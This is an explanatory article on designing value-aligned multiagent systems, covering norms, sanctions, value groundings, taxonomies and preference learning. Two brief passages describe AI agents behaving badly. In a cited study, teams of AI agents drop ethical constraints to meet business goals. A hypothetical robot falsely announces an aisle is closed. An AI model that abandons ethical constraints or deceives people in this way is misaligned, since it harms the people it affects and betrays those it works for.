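# Value-Aligned Multiagent Systems: How Groups of People and Artificial Agents Are Designed and Tested to Act on Human Values

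## What it means for a group of agents to act on values

A multiagent system is a set of agents that act in a shared environment. An agent is anything that perceives some of its surroundings and chooses what to do next, such as a person, a program or a robot. In road traffic, for example, drivers, cyclists, self-driving cars and traffic-light controllers share a network of streets. Each has only a partial view of the network, and whether anyone arrives safely and on time depends on what the others do. A multiagent system is value-aligned, roughly, when what happens in it promotes what people care about, such as safety, fairness or freedom.

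Researchers have not agreed on a much more exact definition. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 articles and found that by alignment some authors meant matching a machine's objective to a person's, others meant something closer to picking preferred rules, and a few gave no definition. The paper proposes treating alignment as a continuing process between people and machines, since values are abstract and different groups make conflicting demands. The word "value" is also ambiguous. In this field it means an abstract idea of what is desirable, which guides choices across many situations, but machine-learning researchers also use it for the reward that an agent expects to collect.

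### States, actions and norms

To reason about such a system, researchers first need a description of the world that a computer can follow. A state is a snapshot of everything relevant at one moment, such as the position and speed of each vehicle on a road and the colour of each light. An action is something an agent can do in that state, such as braking, and a transition is the step to the next state. *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) represents the world as a triple (S, A, T), where S is the set of states, A the set of actions, and T the set of all transitions (s, a, s′) in which action a leads from state s to state s′. When chance plays a part, T gives probabilities instead, as in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where T(s, a, s′) is the probability of reaching s′ after action a in state s. Braking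 on a wet road can then lead to a safe stop or a collision. When several agents act at once, the next state depends on all their actions together, so a driver cannot work out the result of braking without guessing what the car behind will do.

Norms alter this picture. A norm is a rule that a designer or authority sets, and it may permit, forbid, require, tax or punish an action. Sierra and colleagues give the example of payday. In a world without taxes, receiving a salary moves a person from having x to having x + salary. Under a norm that taxes income at 20%, the same action leads to x + 0.8 × salary. The norm has changed a transition, and a designer can compare the two worlds by following where each one leads. (In ordinary speech "norm" also covers customs that nobody decreed. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, call those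 conventions and keep "norm" for prescriptions.)

Agents can usually break norms, unlike physical constraints. As *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains, a car cannot drive through a wall, but it can pass a red light, and its driver may then face a sanction. Software designers can often make a violation impossible, for example by having an online auction refuse bids after closing time. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, call this regimented enforcement. Under what they call regulated enforcement, agents can still take the forbidden action. A central authority, other agents with a policing role, or the agent itself must then detect the violation, and a sanction follows. *Governing Governance* (2017) gives the case of a passenger who boards a train without a ticket and owes a fine. If the passenger refuses to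 pay, then under a further norm the guard puts the passenger off the train.

A penalty's effect depends on both its size and the chance of detection. Suppose speeding saves a driver time worth €5 and the fine is €100. If cameras catch one speeder in fifty, the expected fine is €2, and a driver who considers only money will speed. If they catch one in ten, the expected fine is €10, and the same driver will slow down. Montes and Sierra treat regimentation as the extreme case in which detection is certain. This simplification is convenient, but it holds only if the penalty is larger than any possible gain. Even when detection is certain, a €100 fine will not stop a driver who would gain €1,000 by speeding.

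Unbreakable rules are sometimes safer, but they leave no room for justified violations, which *Governing Governance* lists among their drawbacks. For example, a driver on the way to hospital may have good reason to exceed the speed limit. Yan and colleagues handle such cases by allowing exceptions to the sanction. In the programming language they extend, a designer can write a rule that fines an agent for missing a deadline unless the agent was in an emergency.

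### Values as motivations

Values explain why a speed limit is a good idea in the first place. Most engineers who work on values start from the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *Understanding values* (Schwartz, 2022) describes them as beliefs about desirable goals that come with strong feeling. They hold across situations, whereas norms usually concern particular actions. Honesty and obedience, for example, can matter at work, in school, in sport and in politics (European Social Survey, *ESS core questionnaire human values*, 2023). People use values to judge actions, policies and one another, mostly without noticing until two values they cherish conflict. They also rank their values by importance, and because almost any act bears on several values at once, this ranking strongly influences what they decide.

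Schwartz identifies ten broad values and arranges them in a circle, with conflicting values on opposite sides. Self-direction and stimulation are opposite security, conformity and tradition, while power and achievement are opposite benevolence and universalism (concern for the welfare of everyone). A person can pursue competing values, but at different times and through different acts. This matters to designers because a rule that increases freedom may well reduce security, and a single rule will seldom serve both equally.

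Engineers adopt only part of this account. Sierra and colleagues keep three features: values refer to desirable goals, transcend particular actions and serve as standards. Montes and Sierra add that values are concepts or beliefs, though little in their method depends on it. In *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, Osman and d'Inverno (2024) make the most careful comparison. They keep the desirable goals and the guidance of behaviour, and they turn the ranking into a measure of each value's importance. They leave open whether a value is a belief, a principle or a conviction, because psychologists disagree, and they postpone the link with emotion to future work.

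The engineers disagree about whether values themselves change with context. Montes and Sierra treat equality as the same value everywhere, although it means redistributing wealth in tax policy and sharing chores evenly at home. Osman and d'Inverno let the set of values itself vary with time and place. They found that firefighters in Costa Rica hold categorically different values from firefighters in Catalonia. The disagreement is partly about wording, since both sides allow the concrete meaning of a value to vary. It makes a practical difference when a community cares about something nobody listed, because a system with a fixed list of values cannot represent it.

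Sierra and colleagues, and later Montes and Sierra, are consequentialists about values, meaning that they judge an action or a norm by the states it brings about. On this view, somebody who values equality between women and men should prefer a state in which both earn the same. This approach makes values computable, but it doesn't fit the belief that lying is wrong regardless of its consequences. Osman and d'Inverno accommodate that belief by allowing a test to apply to the action itself.

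Abstract values also give too little direction. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, imagine a factory that pollutes its region but brings it jobs. One person supports the factory for the good of the community, and another opposes it for the same reason. Tzeng and Dignum consider Schwartz's theory a good starting point, but they think it may overstate how universal values are and doubt that anyone can link its values directly to behaviour. A designer therefore has to give each value a grounding, which is a measurable meaning in one setting. The grounding is usually a function that scores states from -1 (opposes the value) to +1 (promotes it).

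### Rules, reasoning and rewards

A value can enter a multiagent system at three points. Take a street that runs past a school, and the value of safety.

The city can act through the system's rules by setting a low speed limit and enforcing it with a camera. The limit applies to every vehicle, whoever built it. Montes and Sierra favour this approach because the host of a platform often does not develop the agents that use it, and so cannot change how they reason. Sierra and colleagues also separate the rules from the agents because a society designs its norms around its own ranking of values, while the individuals who live under those norms may rank values quite differently.

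A carmaker can build safety into the reasoning of an agent such as a self-driving car. The car's planning software then compares routes by safety, comfort, efficiency and legality, the considerations that *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* names, and may choose a slower road to avoid a school. Montes and Sierra grant that such choices are easy to explain, but object that the method requires a great deal of explicit information and access to the agent's inner workings.

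The carmaker can also put safety into the rewards from which the car learns. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each state) that collects a high total reward. The designer might subtract points whenever the car passes close to a child. If the penalty is too small compared with the points for arriving early, the car will learn to pass close to children. The finished policy may not represent safety explicitly, so the designer has to judge from the car's behaviour whether it has learned to drive safely.

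These routes can be combined. For example, a speeding fine is a rule of the system, but a car that learns while it drives could also receive it as a negative reward.

### Good intentions and bad outcomes

A group of agents can fail to act on good values even when each of its members does. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, tuned one language model to American driving rules and another to Indian ones, then put both on the same road with an ambulance. American drivers pull over to the right to let an ambulance pass, while Indian drivers, who drive on the left, pull over to the left. The models blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 runs, although they had the same goal and either convention would have cleared the road if both had followed it. Hammond and colleagues call this miscoordination, and they distinguish it from conflict, in which agents fail to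 cooperate because their goals differ. Conflict can arise even when every agent serves its own user faithfully, because the users may want incompatible things.

Shared resources create a different problem. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) studies language-model agents that draw on a common energy reserve, where each withdrawal meets a real need but the withdrawals together deplete the reserve. In a hypothetical example, a reserve holds 100 units and grows by 10% each morning before five agents make their withdrawals. If each agent takes 2 units a day, the reserve stays at 100. If each takes 4 because its user could use that much, fewer than 6 units are left by the eighth day to meet a demand of 20. This can happen even if no agent is selfish or careless. A daily quota of 2 units per agent would prevent it, but that is a rule for the whole group, which no agent could establish by improving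 its own conduct.

More realistic experiments support the same conclusion. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks, set in a consultancy and a software company. The teams met business goals better but followed their ethical specifications less closely. Agents working on a narrow part of a task dropped ethical constraints that applied to the whole, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) rightly cautions that no study of this kind established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they met. The experiment is therefore good evidence that safety training for individual models does not carry over to a team by itself, but it does not show whether perfectly aligned agents would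 fail in the same way. Examples like the reserve can answer that question, because their results follow from arithmetic.

### Four challenges and an order of work

Osman and d'Inverno (2023), in *Human Values in Multi-Agent Systems*, divide the problem of building a value-aligned system into four challenges.

One task is to identify the values at stake, how they relate and how much each matters. Ready-made lists such as Schwartz's don't suit some settings, and asking users to write out their values in full is too demanding. Osman and d'Inverno suggest that software propose a model of a person's values, which the person then approves or corrects in broad terms.

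A group also has to move from individual to collective values. People may calculate a compromise or reach one through argument, and they have to agree on what a value means as well as how important it is. An individual's own values need not change. If they differ enough from the group's, the individual may leave, or may have no choice but to stay and work under values it does not share.

The third challenge is deciding with values, which means an agent has to weigh its own value system and its group's whenever it chooses an action. The last challenge is for the designer to keep the whole system aligned over time and to have evidence that it is. Users come and go and their values shift, so a check before launch is not enough. Osman and d'Inverno therefore want software that measures alignment while the system runs.

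Osman (2025), in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems*, later condensed this programme into a definition. A value-aware AI system identifies and understands a person's value system, abides by it, and explains its own behaviour and that of others in its terms. This requires more than alignment, since a street with a well-chosen speed limit may be perfectly aligned with safety although nothing in it represents safety. Osman's group is developing a system with a Barcelona hospital, Hospital del Mar, to give doctors feedback on how well a possible treatment satisfies four principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting the patient's autonomy, and justice. Of the three abilities in the definition, Osman singles out explanation as underdeveloped. This gap matters because doctors would rely on explanations to notice that the system had misunderstood one of the principles.

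These demands impose an order on the designer's work. The designer first chooses the variables that describe a state, since nobody can score a system for equal pay if its states do not record who earns what. The designer then defines each value in terms of those variables, finds out how important each value is to the people concerned, and settles on a value system they can share. The designer needs this shared system as a standard for comparing norms and choosing the system's rules. Where the designer also controls some of the agents, the same standard can shape their reasoning or rewards. Testing comes last and has to cover the agents together, since two cars that each pass a driving test may still block an ambulance. Montes and Sierra expect designers to examine the resulting rules and, if they find something unacceptable, to go back and change their earlier choices.

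## Giving each value a meaning that can be checked

A designer must first choose which values to define. The easiest option is a ready-made list such as Schwartz's ten values. Psychologists have tested that list in many countries, so the designer can use existing questionnaires and compare the answers with results from elsewhere. But the list covers life in general, and a town choosing an energy policy would probably learn more by asking residents to rank landscape preservation against energy independence than security against self-direction.

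A fixed list also limits software that estimates people's values from tweets or product reviews. Osman and d'Inverno point out that these programs usually start from a list like Schwartz's.

### Lists made for one setting

*Axies* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for finding the values that matter in one setting. A small group of annotators reads citizens' written opinions on an issue and names the value behind each one. For example, someone who wants shops to reopen because their owners are losing their savings might be expressing economic security. Because there can be tens of thousands of opinions, a program chooses which ones to show. It represents the meaning of each opinion as a list of numbers, then picks the opinion that differs most from those the annotators have already seen. Each annotator works alone until new opinions stop adding values. The group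 then meets to merge its lists, starting with the most similar pair of values because they are the most likely to be duplicates.

In the first test, six annotators in two groups listed values for two issues, Covid-19 measures and sustainable energy. Two policy experts and 52 paid online workers then judged the lists. Liscio and colleagues found that the values were specific to their issue, understandable to outsiders and consistent between annotators. The two groups used different names and drew some boundaries between values differently, but every value on one group's list overlapped with at least one value on the other's.

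The researchers later compared these lists with Schwartz's. The two experts, who did not know which list each value came from, rated from 1 to 5 how much knowing citizens' views on it would help them make policy on Covid-19 or energy. They rated values tailored to the issue much higher than Schwartz's values or those drawn from the other issue. Another 72 online workers, each given one list, rated how clear its values were and used them to label citizens' opinions. The workers recognised the tailored values in opinions more often than Schwartz's and agreed more about which value an opinion expressed. However, they found Schwartz's list about as clear as the Covid-19 lists and clearer than the energy lists, which included a puzzling value called "distrust".

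This is reasonable evidence for tailored lists when the decision concerns one issue, though it comes from a narrow group of people. The policy experts were graduate students, and all the annotators were highly educated people between 20 and 35 who lived in the Netherlands. Agreement among the online workers was low with every list, including the tailored ones. When people disagree about which value an opinion expresses, a program trained on their labels will reflect that disagreement.

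Designers can also combine the two approaches. At Hospital del Mar, the four principles of medical ethics were already established in the profession, and the doctors added cost efficiency, pain control and quality of life in discussion with Osman and d'Inverno. No general list of values would have suggested these additions so directly.

### A taxonomy of fairness

Even when people agree on a list of values, a computer cannot check a value from its name alone. McKinlay and colleagues observe that the hundreds of guidelines for AI too often describe values in vague language, which leaves developers to work out what the words mean in their own projects.

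Osman and d'Inverno propose to do this openly with a value taxonomy, a graph that leads from the name of a value down to properties that a program can verify. A label node holds a name, such as "fairness" or "reciprocity". A property node holds a test, such as whether a member of a group has offered help more often than they have asked for it. Arrows run from general ideas to more specific ones and never form a loop, and property nodes appear only at the bottom. An idea may sit under several others, as equal treatment does under both equality and social justice. Each node can also have a number for its importance, which in their examples ranges from -1 (the group opposes it) to 1 (it has the highest importance).

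Their main example is uHelp, an app for finding help with everyday tasks, such as covering a work shift or lending chairs for a party. A community of single parents in Barcelona understood fairness as balanced give and take, meaning that nobody should keep asking for help without ever offering any. One version of the property, from Osman and d'Inverno (2023), lets members ask for help at most 125% as often as they have given it, so someone who has helped eight times may ask ten times.

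Even this simple rule depends on what counts as giving help. If the app counts only accepted offers, a member who volunteers every week but never gets picked would soon lose the right to ask for help. Osman and d'Inverno imagine a community later noticing this and adding another property that counts offers instead.

The designers made a larger change after discussing the app with a community of volunteers who support older people. Most older members would ask for help and offer none, so a rule requiring members to give help as well as receive it would exclude the people the community was meant to serve. Fairness in this community came to mean that the volunteers should share the work evenly. The corresponding property requires the difference between the actual distribution of tasks and an equal one to stay below a threshold.

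Suppose four volunteers have done 8, 4, 4 and 4 tasks. An equal split would be 5 each, so 3 of the 20 tasks, or 15%, would have to be reassigned. If the community tolerates up to 20%, the property holds, but only just. Osman and d'Inverno's formula gives it a score of 1 - 0.15/0.20 = 0.25, where 1 would mean a perfectly even split.

Both communities could keep the word "fairness" without agreeing on one definition. The volunteers' version of the taxonomy sets the importance of both give-and-take properties to 0 and that of the even split to 0.9. In the worked example, the single parents then see the new property, like it, and adopt it at 0.7 alongside a limit on requests at 0.8. A program needs only the property nodes to judge behaviour, while the label nodes help people discuss whether the graph leaves out some part of fairness. For instance, uHelp's taxonomy contains "fitting reward", the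 idea that harder tasks should earn more, but it will have no effect on any score until somebody writes a test for it.

To keep importance coherent across the graph, Osman and d'Inverno require a parent's importance to be an average of its children's, so fairness can't matter more than the most important of its parts or less than the least important. People's stated priorities often break this rule. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) suggests that software could point out such inconsistencies and help people resolve them.

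One way to score a whole community is to multiply how well it satisfies each property by that property's importance, then average the results. If a community satisfies give and take to degree 0.5 with importance 1, and the even split to degree 0.9 with importance 0.5, its score is (0.5 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5) / 2 = 0.475. A community that satisfied both perfectly would score only 0.75, because the formula divides by the number of properties instead of their total importance. Dividing by the total importance would make a score of 1 mean full alignment, and the community in the example would then score about 0.63.

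The published formula for give and take contradicts the rule it is meant to express. The rule is that members should not ask for more help than they offer, but the formula requires requests divided by offers to be greater than 1, and its score rises with the ratio. It therefore gives the best scores to someone who asks constantly and hardly ever offers. Any reader can correct this slip on paper, but a running app would reward the greed that the single parents wanted to prevent, and would still report that the property held. Such errors are a risk because stakeholders agree on the labels while engineers write the properties. Stakeholders may not be able to read a formula, but they can check its results on a few cases where they already know the right answer.

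### Scoring a state of the world

When two rules both fail a yes-or-no property, the property can't show by how much each one fails, so Montes and Sierra write the grounding of each value v as a function f_v from the set of states S to the interval [-1, 1], where 0 marks a neutral state. Each function is specific to one system, because the states of another system contain different information.

The grounding for economic equality uses the Gini index, a standard measure of how unequally people share income or wealth. The index is 0 when everybody has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person in a large population has everything. The grounding is f(s) = 1 - 2 × Gini(s), so a Gini index of 0 scores 1, an index of 0.3 scores 0.4, and an index of 0.5 scores 0.

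A formula that works for a large population can fail for a small one. With two people, the Gini index can't exceed 0.5, even if one of them owns everything, so the grounding would score total inequality as 0, or neutral. With 200 people, one person owning everything gives an index of 0.995 and a score of -0.99, as the designer intended. Testing the function on the best and worst possible states would expose the problem.

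Some groundings score things other than states or use numbers outside this interval. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lets the function score anything people choose between, such as travel routes, and return any real number, such as the negative of a route's travel time. It also treats these functions as something a program can learn from data. Montes and Sierra prefer to leave the meaning of a value entirely to the designer, and they keep scores within fixed bounds to make different values easier to compare.

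### Scoring a set of rules

Besides scoring states, a designer has to work out which states the rules lead to, because a designer chooses rules and can't choose states directly. To do this, the designer models the world with the rules in place and generates paths through it. A path is a sequence of states in which each follows from the one before through some action. Most systems have far too many paths to list, so the designer randomly samples paths of a fixed length.

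Sierra and colleagues assess every step of a path. They define a preference Prf_v(s, s′), between -1 and 1, which measures how much better or worse the later state s′ is than the earlier state s with respect to value v. A rule's alignment with v is the average preference over all the steps of all the sampled paths.

Montes and Sierra apply f_v only to the final state of each path and take the expected score, which in practice is the average over many simulated paths.

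Averaging over steps measures how much a situation improves or worsens by a value's standard, while scoring the end state measures how good the situation is. *Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) adopts the average over steps and gives the example of a self-driving car that can be in a safe state, an unsafe state or an accident. Under a rule that it must always drive slowly, the car stays safe, so nothing changes and the rule scores 0 for safety. Under a rule that lets it drive fast when safe, it can move into the unsafe state (a loss of 0.2) and then into an accident (a further loss of 0.4), and the average is about -0.22. The slow rule correctly scores higher, but a car that had already crashed and stayed crashed would also score 0, because nothing changes. A designer can therefore use the average to tell which of two rules is better from the same starting point, but it gives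 little indication of whether either is good enough.

The basic version of the step-by-step score counts every path equally, so a freak accident affects it as much as an ordinary commute. Both Sierra and colleagues and Barez and Torr adopt this as a simplification and suggest weighting paths by their probability. A simulation of how agents really behave does this automatically, because common paths appear more often in the sample. Barez and Torr add that nobody had yet tested their version on real situations.

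In one important case, the two scores always rank rules in the same order. Suppose the preference between two states is simply the fall in inequality from one to the next, so that Prf(s, s′) = I(s) - I(s′), where I is some measure of inequality. Take a path on which inequality goes from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.3. The preferences for the two steps are -0.3 and +0.2, which add up to -0.1. That is the same as 0.2 - 0.3, the inequality at the start minus the inequality at the end. The middle state has cancelled out, and it always will:

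[I(s₀) - I(s₁)] + [I(s₁) - I(s₂)] + … + [I(sₙ₋₁) - I(sₙ)] = I(s₀) - I(sₙ)

If all paths start from the same state and have the same length, the average over steps depends only on the average inequality at the end. The final-state score also depends only on that average when its grounding is a straight-line function such as 1 - 2 × I. The rule that leaves less inequality at the end, on average, therefore scores higher on both measures.

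A designer might choose the step-by-step score to take into account the states along the way, but because of this cancellation, they don't affect the score under this kind of preference. A rule that leads through years of extreme inequality and back again scores the same as one that keeps things steady. Montes and Sierra mention the alternative of applying the grounding to every state the system visits and combining the results. If the scores along a path are 0.8, -0.9 and 0.8, the final state gives 0.8, the average is about 0.23 and the minimum is -0.9. For safety, the minimum may well be the right choice, since a good final state doesn't undo a fatal accident along the way.

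With other preferences, the scores for individual steps don't cancel out. Suppose a person scores each step by how much his wealth has grown, as a share of his wealth after the step. Growing from 10 to 20 scores 0.5 and from 20 to 30 scores 0.33, for a total of 0.83. Staying at 10 and then growing to 30 scores 0 and 0.67, for a total of 0.67. Both paths go from 10 to 30 in two steps, but their totals differ. With a preference like this, the two alignment scores can lead to different conclusions about which rule is better.

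### Equality in a repeated game

Sierra and colleagues tried their score on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gains 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gains 9 and the cooperator gains nothing. The players repeat the game, and the state of the world is the pair (x, y) of their total gains so far.

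The rules being compared are taxes on the gains from each round. An incremental tax takes nothing from a gain of 0 or 3, 3 from a gain of 6, and 5 from a gain of 9. The alternatives are a flat tax of one third and no tax. The players keep the following amounts.

| Gain in the round | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Incremental tax | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| One-third tax | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

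Equality can mean different things to different people, so Sierra and colleagues wrote four versions of it from the point of view of a player who gains x while the other player gains y. They measure inequality as the difference between the two gains divided by the larger one, |x - y| / max(x, y).

- Equality only: the player prefers states with less inequality.
- Equality with own gain: the player multiplies the equality of the new state by the relative growth of his own gain, so that equality counts only if he does not lose by it.
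- Own gain with equality: the player wants to gain more, provided that equality does not fall.
- Own gain only: the player ignores equality altogether.

The players chose their moves at random, except that in most runs one player always cooperated or always defected. The sample for each combination was 20,000 games of ten rounds.

In every run where one player's move was fixed, the incremental tax was best for the player who cares only about equality. For the two mixed versions, the three tax rules tied except when the other player always defected. In that case the incremental tax was best, because it takes most from the player who is exploiting the other. The player who cares only about his own gain never preferred a tax to no tax. When both players moved at random, they ended up with similar gains, so there was little inequality to correct and no version favoured any of the rules.

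A single game shows where the ranking for pure equality comes from. Suppose one player cooperates in all ten rounds and the other in only five. The cooperator gains 6 in five rounds and nothing in the rest, for a total of 30. The other gains 6 five times and 9 five times, for a total of 75. Inequality is 45/75 = 0.60. Under the incremental tax, the players keep 15 and 35, and inequality falls to 20/35, or about 0.57. Under the one-third tax, they keep 20 and 50, and inequality stays at 0.60, because a flat tax shrinks both amounts in the same proportion and so never changes this measure.

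Since both players start with nothing, the step-by-step score for this game is minus the final inequality divided by ten. That gives about -0.057 for the incremental tax and -0.060 for the others. All the scores are negative because the players began equal and ended unequal, even under the best tax. The gap is larger when the player with the fixed move always defects. If the other player then cooperates half the time, the gains are 60 and 15, and the incremental tax cuts inequality from 0.75 to 0.57.

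This grounding of equality ignores total and lowest wealth. Both players end up poorer under the incremental tax than under the flat one, with 15 and 35 instead of 20 and 50, and nobody receives the tax money. Philosophers call reducing inequality without benefiting anyone levelling down, and many of them doubt that it can be an improvement in any respect. A designer who shares that doubt would need to add total or lowest wealth to the grounding, or represent it as a separate value.

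The study gives better evidence that definitions matter than it does about the effects of taxes. The incremental tax makes mutual cooperation worth no more than mutual defection (3 each), which would remove real players' reason to cooperate, but the players in the study do not react to the rules. The formulas also have problems. The one for "own gain with equality" subtracts the other player's growth from the player's own. If both have 10 and one of them moves to 20, that player's score is +0.25, although equality has fallen. The formula for "own gain only" measures relative growth, which a flat tax can't affect, so as printed it cannot produce the reported ranking, in which having no tax scores above the flat tax in several runs. That ranking seems to follow the amounts that the players keep.

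### Robots in a market

In a hypothetical example, a designer might use such scores to weigh two values against each other when setting a rule for the speed of delivery robots that share a covered market with walkers. Slow robots block people's way, while fast robots clear the aisles quickly but come close to hitting people.

The designer scores freedom of movement as 2 × (the share of walkers who get through unobstructed) - 1, which gives 1 if everyone gets through and -1 if nobody does. Safety is 1 - (near misses per 100 crossings)/10, with a minimum of -1, so zero near misses score 1 and ten per 100 crossings score 0. Suppose simulations of the three speeds give these results.

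| Robot speed | Walkers unobstructed | Near misses per 100 crossings | Freedom | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 60% | 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Medium | 80% | 5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Fast | 90% | 20 | 0.8 | -1 |

No speed is best for both values, so the choice depends on their relative importance. Let w be the weight of safety, between 0 and 1, and 1 - w the weight of freedom. The total for slow robots is 0.8w + 0.2(1 - w) = 0.2 + 0.6w. For medium speed it is 0.6 - 0.1w, and for fast robots it is 0.8 - 1.8w. Slow robots have the highest total when w is above about 0.57, fast robots when w is below about 0.12, and medium-speed robots when w is between those values.

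This helps a town council that can't agree on an exact weight. Councillors who would give safety anything from 15% to 55% of the weight all have the same best rule, so they don't need to settle on a number. Someone who wants fast robots has to argue that safety deserves less than an eighth of the weight, which is a much clearer position than being in favour of efficiency.

The state must include running counts of crossings, near misses and blocked walkers, so that the final state summarizes the whole day. The market is empty at closing time, so a final state that recorded only everyone's position could not be used to assess either value.

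### What a measure leaves out

A grounding uses features of a state to stand in for the value, so Montes and Sierra call these features proxies. A proxy always leaves something out, and in the market this can happen in several ways.

Near misses are an imperfect proxy for danger, since a brush with a robot carrying bread is less serious than one with a robot carrying gas bottles. The measure also counts only the people who come. If frail visitors find fast robots frightening and stay at home, fewer slow walkers will be in the way, and both scores may improve because the rule has driven out the people it harmed most. Finally, the floor at -1 gives 20 near misses per 100 crossings the same score as 50, so a program searching for the best rule would have no basis for preferring the less dangerous one.

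Some published studies also use narrow proxies for values. In a simulated tax system, Montes and Sierra measure fairness by the share of tax evaders who end up in the poorest fifth of society. This measure leaves out how the rules treat everyone who pays.

Designers can fill some of these gaps by recording more data. The market could log the weight of each load, or survey people who have stopped coming. Each addition can introduce new errors and makes the grounding harder to explain to the people whose value it is supposed to express. It also matters who looks for the gaps, because a volunteer who helps frail visitors with their shopping would think of them immediately, while an engineer may not.

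Scoring states can also leave out how agents reached them. Suppose one robot clears an aisle by waiting for people to pass, and another clears it by falsely announcing that the aisle is closed. If the state records only who stands where, the two robots get the same score for honesty. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (2023) instead relates values directly to actions, through what it calls a value judgment function. A false announcement can then count against honesty whatever it leads to, but someone has to judge the actions in advance. Montes and Sierra criticize earlier work of this kind for assuming the link between norms and values without checking what the norms would bring about.

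### Values on one scale

Adding up weighted scores assumes that safety and freedom are commensurable, meaning that some amount of one is worth a given amount of the other. Many people reject this, at least for some values. They may think that no number of unobstructed shoppers could make up for an injured child, and that anyone who looks for such a number misunderstands what a child's safety is.

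Sierra and colleagues partly accept the charge. They acknowledge that judging values by their consequences eventually commits them to commensurable values, but it doesn't commit them to any particular way of combining those values. A designer can still choose which variables represent each value, how to score them and how to combine the scores.

That reply answers the complaint that one formula is arbitrary. It is less convincing to someone who denies that any exchange rate between values exists, and letting designers choose the formula creates its own problem. In the market, suppose the designer had divided near misses by 20 instead of 10. Safety would then be 0.9 for slow robots, 0.75 for medium and 0 for fast. With a weight of 0.65 on safety, slow robots win on the original scale and medium ones win on the new scale, though neither the market nor the council's priorities have changed.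 Even when both values are scored between -1 and 1, a safety score of 0.5 equals a freedom score of 0.5 only if people agree that those two situations are equally good. A weight has meaning only in relation to the scales used to measure the values, so a designer should ask people to weigh concrete outcomes, such as 3 more near misses against 20 more people in every hundred who get through freely.

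A more practical defence is that someone has to set the speed anyway. A council that picks medium speed acts as though safety's weight lies between 0.12 and 0.57, even if it never writes down a number, and writing one down at least lets others challenge it. This is a good argument for openness, but it doesn't prove that the values share a scale. People often choose between things they can't compare, and their choice need not imply a rate at which they would trade one for the other.

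Designers can also make some choices without a common scale. They can discard any rule that is worse than another on every value. For example, they could reject a speed that scored 0.1 for freedom and 0.4 for safety without using weights, because slow robots score higher on both. They can also set a minimum for one value and maximise another. If the council requires a safety score of at least 0.5, it rules out fast robots and then picks medium speed, because that leaves walkers freer than slow robots do. If it requires 0.6, only slow robots are left. The council still has to decide where to set the minimum, but it can discuss this as a limit on near misses (5 in every 100 crossings for a score of 0.5, or 4 for 0.6) without asking anyone what a near miss is worth.

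## Learning what people value from their choices

In the market example, the designer wrote the scores for freedom and safety by hand. Doing the same for a real institution is slow. During 2023 and 2024, researchers spent several months with three doctors from Hospital del Mar trying to turn the principles of medical ethics into formulas. Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues (2024), in *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles*, report that the group could list the facts about a patient that bear on benefit and harm, but needed long discussions to work out how to combine them. The result would still have reflected only three people's views. Osman points out that even income inequality has many competing formulas. Some designers therefore want programs to learn values from the comparisons and choices that people make.

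Such a program has to learn both the grounding of each value, for example what makes a car journey more or less sustainable, and the weight each person gives to that value. Two drivers may agree about which route burns less fuel but choose different routes because only one of them cares about saving fuel. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats the grounding as common to a whole society and the weights as personal.

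The paper's running example shows why a program needs both. A short route through the city centre scores -1.8 for efficiency and -2.0 for sustainability, while a highway scores -2.1 and -1.2. The scores are costs, so numbers closer to zero are better. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability gets a total of 2 × (-1.8) - 2.0 = -5.6 for the city centre and 2 × (-2.1) - 1.2 = -5.4 for the highway. She takes the highway, although it is slower and efficiency matters most to her. Someone who saw only her choice would probably conclude that she cares more about sustainability.

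The method needs a fixed list of value labels in advance. It also assumes that a route's score for a value is the sum of its parts' scores, and that people combine their values in a weighted sum with non-negative weights.

### Learning what a value means

The program learns the grounding by preference-based reinforcement learning, which works out a reward from comparisons between pairs of options. For each value, experts compare two trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions such as a whole car journey. They give a number y between 0 and 1 for how much better the first trajectory, τ, does than the second, τ′. If A is the true score, the number should be

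y = exp A(τ) / (exp A(τ) + exp A(τ′))

Equal trajectories get 0.5. Against the highway, the city-centre route gets about 0.57 for efficiency, a slight advantage, and 0.31 for sustainability, a clear disadvantage. This formula is the Bradley-Terry model. Here y measures the size of the difference, though statisticians usually read it as the probability that somebody prefers the first option.

A neural network begins with arbitrary scores for each step of a journey. The program adds up the scores along both trajectories, puts the totals into the same formula and adjusts the network until the results match the experts' numbers. It does this separately for each value. The sizes of the scores matter because weights will later multiply them. If the scores showed only that the highway was better for sustainability, the program couldn't calculate whether the gain made up for the lost time.

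The researchers prove that this works under ideal conditions. The formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so a perfect match fixes the difference for every compared pair. If a chain of comparisons links all the trajectories, the learned scores can differ from the true ones only by a constant added to all of them, which doesn't change the ranking. When the true scores are a weighted sum of p measurable features, comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen trajectories are enough.

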